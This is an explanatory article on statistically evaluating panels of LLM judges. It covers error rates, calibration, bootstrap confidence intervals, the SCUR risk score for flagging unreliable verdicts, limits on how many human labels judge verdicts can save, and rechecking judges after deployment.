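For verdicts, the evaluator should report accuracy and both error rates (the share of incorrect answers passed and the share of correct answers failed). These rates can vary between kinds of item, so they are worth calculating separately for the main kinds. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge does better on some parts of the data than on others.

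Rules that output probabilities are usually scored with log loss or the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Both reward a rule for giving its true chance of being right, but log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Raising the probability of a wrong verdict from 0.90 to 0.99 increases its Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles its log loss from 2.3 to 4.6. A single confident mistake can therefore dominate the log loss of a small sample.

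McNemar's test doesn't apply to these measures. Kotawala recommends the paired bootstrap for graded results. A program draws items from the sample with replacement until it has as many as the original sample, calculates the difference between the two rules' results on those items, and repeats this thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval.

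When a rule is used to rank systems, the evaluator can measure the rank correlation between its ranking and a reference ranking of the same systems. The bootstrap should then resample whole prompts, keeping every system's response to each one. Adding prompts makes the ranking of these systems more certain, but it doesn't show how well the rule would rank other systems.

### Does 95% mean 95%?

To check a rule's stated probabilities, the evaluator groups verdicts with similar probabilities and counts how many in each group are right. Suppose 200 verdicts have probabilities between 93% and 97%, with an average of 95%. About 190 should be right, and chance would rarely move the count by more than six. If only 180 are right, the rule is overconfident.

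A small group of verdicts can't show whether a rule's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a rule gives each of 20 verdicts a 95% probability of being right. Even if that probability is accurate, 17 or fewer will be right about 8% of the time, so a result of 17 out of 20 (85%) is weak evidence of a problem.

Li also reports the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of verdicts, sorted by confidence. It can't replace log loss or the Brier score. If 70% of answers are correct, a rule that passes every answer with 70% confidence has no calibration error, but it can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

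The check has to include unanimous items, because they usually have the highest stated certainty and go unreviewed. Kohli's panel was wrong on 9.1% of them in one dataset. If a check of 100 unanimous items finds no errors, their true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Evaluators can label more of the split items than a random draw would include, as long as they weight the results by each group's share of all items. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 7,000 of 10,000 items and split on 3,000. People label 150 of each and find six errors among the unanimous items (4%) and 45 among the split ones (30%). The overall error rate is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 30% = 11.8%, not the 17% found in the sample. Unanimous items account for about a quarter of the errors.

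### Finding unreliable verdicts

A labelled sample measures how often a rule errs, but evaluators also want to know which new verdicts to send to a human. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, released in October 2026, compares several signals for this that need no labels. The simplest is the vote split. The others are the uncertainty of a Dawid–Skene model, that of the judges' average probability, and each judge's own uncertainty averaged over the panel.

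The paper's own score, SCUR, combines up to three signals:

- how close the panel's pooled preference is to even;
- how uncertain each judge is and how far its probability is from the one predicted from the other judges' responses;
- how much the probabilities change when the responses swap places or the grading instructions change.

SCUR turns each signal into a percentile among unlabelled items. If the three percentiles, written as fractions, are u, c and s, the risk is

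1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

One extreme signal is enough to raise the risk. In one Chatbot Arena example, all the judges chose the wrong response. The first two percentiles were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but the item was among the most sensitive to response order, so its risk was 0.97.

The researchers used half of each benchmark's items to fit the model, 30% to set the percentiles and 20% to test the scores, and repeated this five times. The table shows averages across the five benchmarks, which cover human preferences, made-up information, exam questions and instruction following. The middle column shows the chance that a wrong verdict gets a higher risk than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

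| Signal | Wrong verdict ranked riskier | Errors in the safest half |
|---|---|---|
| Vote split | 0.629 | 19.7% |
| Each judge's own uncertainty | 0.632 | 20.3% |
| Dawid–Skene uncertainty | 0.653 | 18.0% |
| Judges' average probability | 0.673 | 17.4% |
| SCUR | 0.702 | 14.7% |

The majority vote was wrong on 26.9% of all items, so every signal helps, but even the safest half still contains too many errors to be considered safe. SCUR did best on every benchmark, though some of its advantage probably comes from extra information. On three benchmarks it used verdicts from both response orders, and on two of those it also used verdicts from three sets of grading instructions, while the simpler signals used only the original condition. On the other two benchmarks, where all the methods had the same verdicts, its lead over the average probability in the middle column was only 0.004 and 0.007.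 Even so, it cut errors in the safest half from 7.9% to 6.2% on the exam questions.

SCUR was also better at ranking items with the same judge-by-judge votes, scoring 0.693 against 0.621 for the best alternative. The vote split and Dawid–Skene can't do better than 0.5 on these items because they give them all the same risk. But if every judge is confident, consistent and wrong, all of SCUR's signals can be low. Calculating the score also requires the judges' probabilities, and it only ranks items by risk, so the evaluator needs labels to set the cutoff.

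### How many human labels a panel can save

Human labels can also correct the score that a panel gives a system. Suppose a panel passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers that people have also graded, the panel passes 79% and people pass 72%. Subtracting the seven-point difference from 80% gives an estimate of 73%. This removes the panel's bias, but the correction's error depends on the number of human labels.

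Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how much this approach can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's pass or fail verdicts and the human ones, then even unlimited free verdicts are worth no more than multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 5.3. High agreement doesn't guarantee high correlation. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge accurately grades 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the incorrect ones. Then ρ² is only 0.39, and the multiplier is 1.64.

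Dorner and colleagues show that the multiplier can't exceed 2 when the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the system's success rate. In their experiments, which used models that are now old, the multiplier stayed below 2 for pass or fail verdicts except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped somewhat.

The proof covers any source of cheap verdicts, including the combined verdicts of a panel. A panel can save more labels if grading is easier than answering. For example, if the panel makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the limit rises to 4.

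Without human labels, small differences between systems are hard to trust. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of each system's answers could still overrate one system by five points and underrate another by five, so Dorner and colleagues' result guarantees the right order only for gaps of more than 10 points.

### After deployment

A test result applies to the judges and items tested, so the evaluator should keep a fixed set of labelled items and run the panel on it regularly.

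A new model version is the clearest reason to rerun the test, given the shifts in severity that Sunkavalli found. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicts that scores will shift more than pairwise preferences when the judge model changes. An evaluator who averages scores therefore has more reason to recheck the panel than one who pools pairwise preferences.

Agreement rates between judges can reveal changes that a provider hasn't announced. If two judges agree on about 85% of 1,000 new items each week, chance alone will often move the figure by a point or two, but rarely by more than three. A larger change means that either a judge or the mix of items has changed, and rerunning the fixed set helps to show which. If a judge runs with randomness, some verdicts will differ on the rerun even if the judge hasn't changed. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026),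 GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1. Agreement can also rise because both judges have started making the same mistakes.

A judge's weight may also jump when the evaluator refits the rule. With 200 labels and an accuracy of 0.8, a log-odds weight has a standard error of about 0.18, so weights fitted on two separate samples will typically differ by about 0.25. A jump from 1.4 to 2.4 is too large to be chance. In logistic regression, weight can shift between two nearly identical judges, which is harmless because the combined verdicts don't change. In a Dawid–Skene model, a jump may mean that the algorithm has reached a different solution, so the evaluator should check the new verdicts against labelled items before using them.
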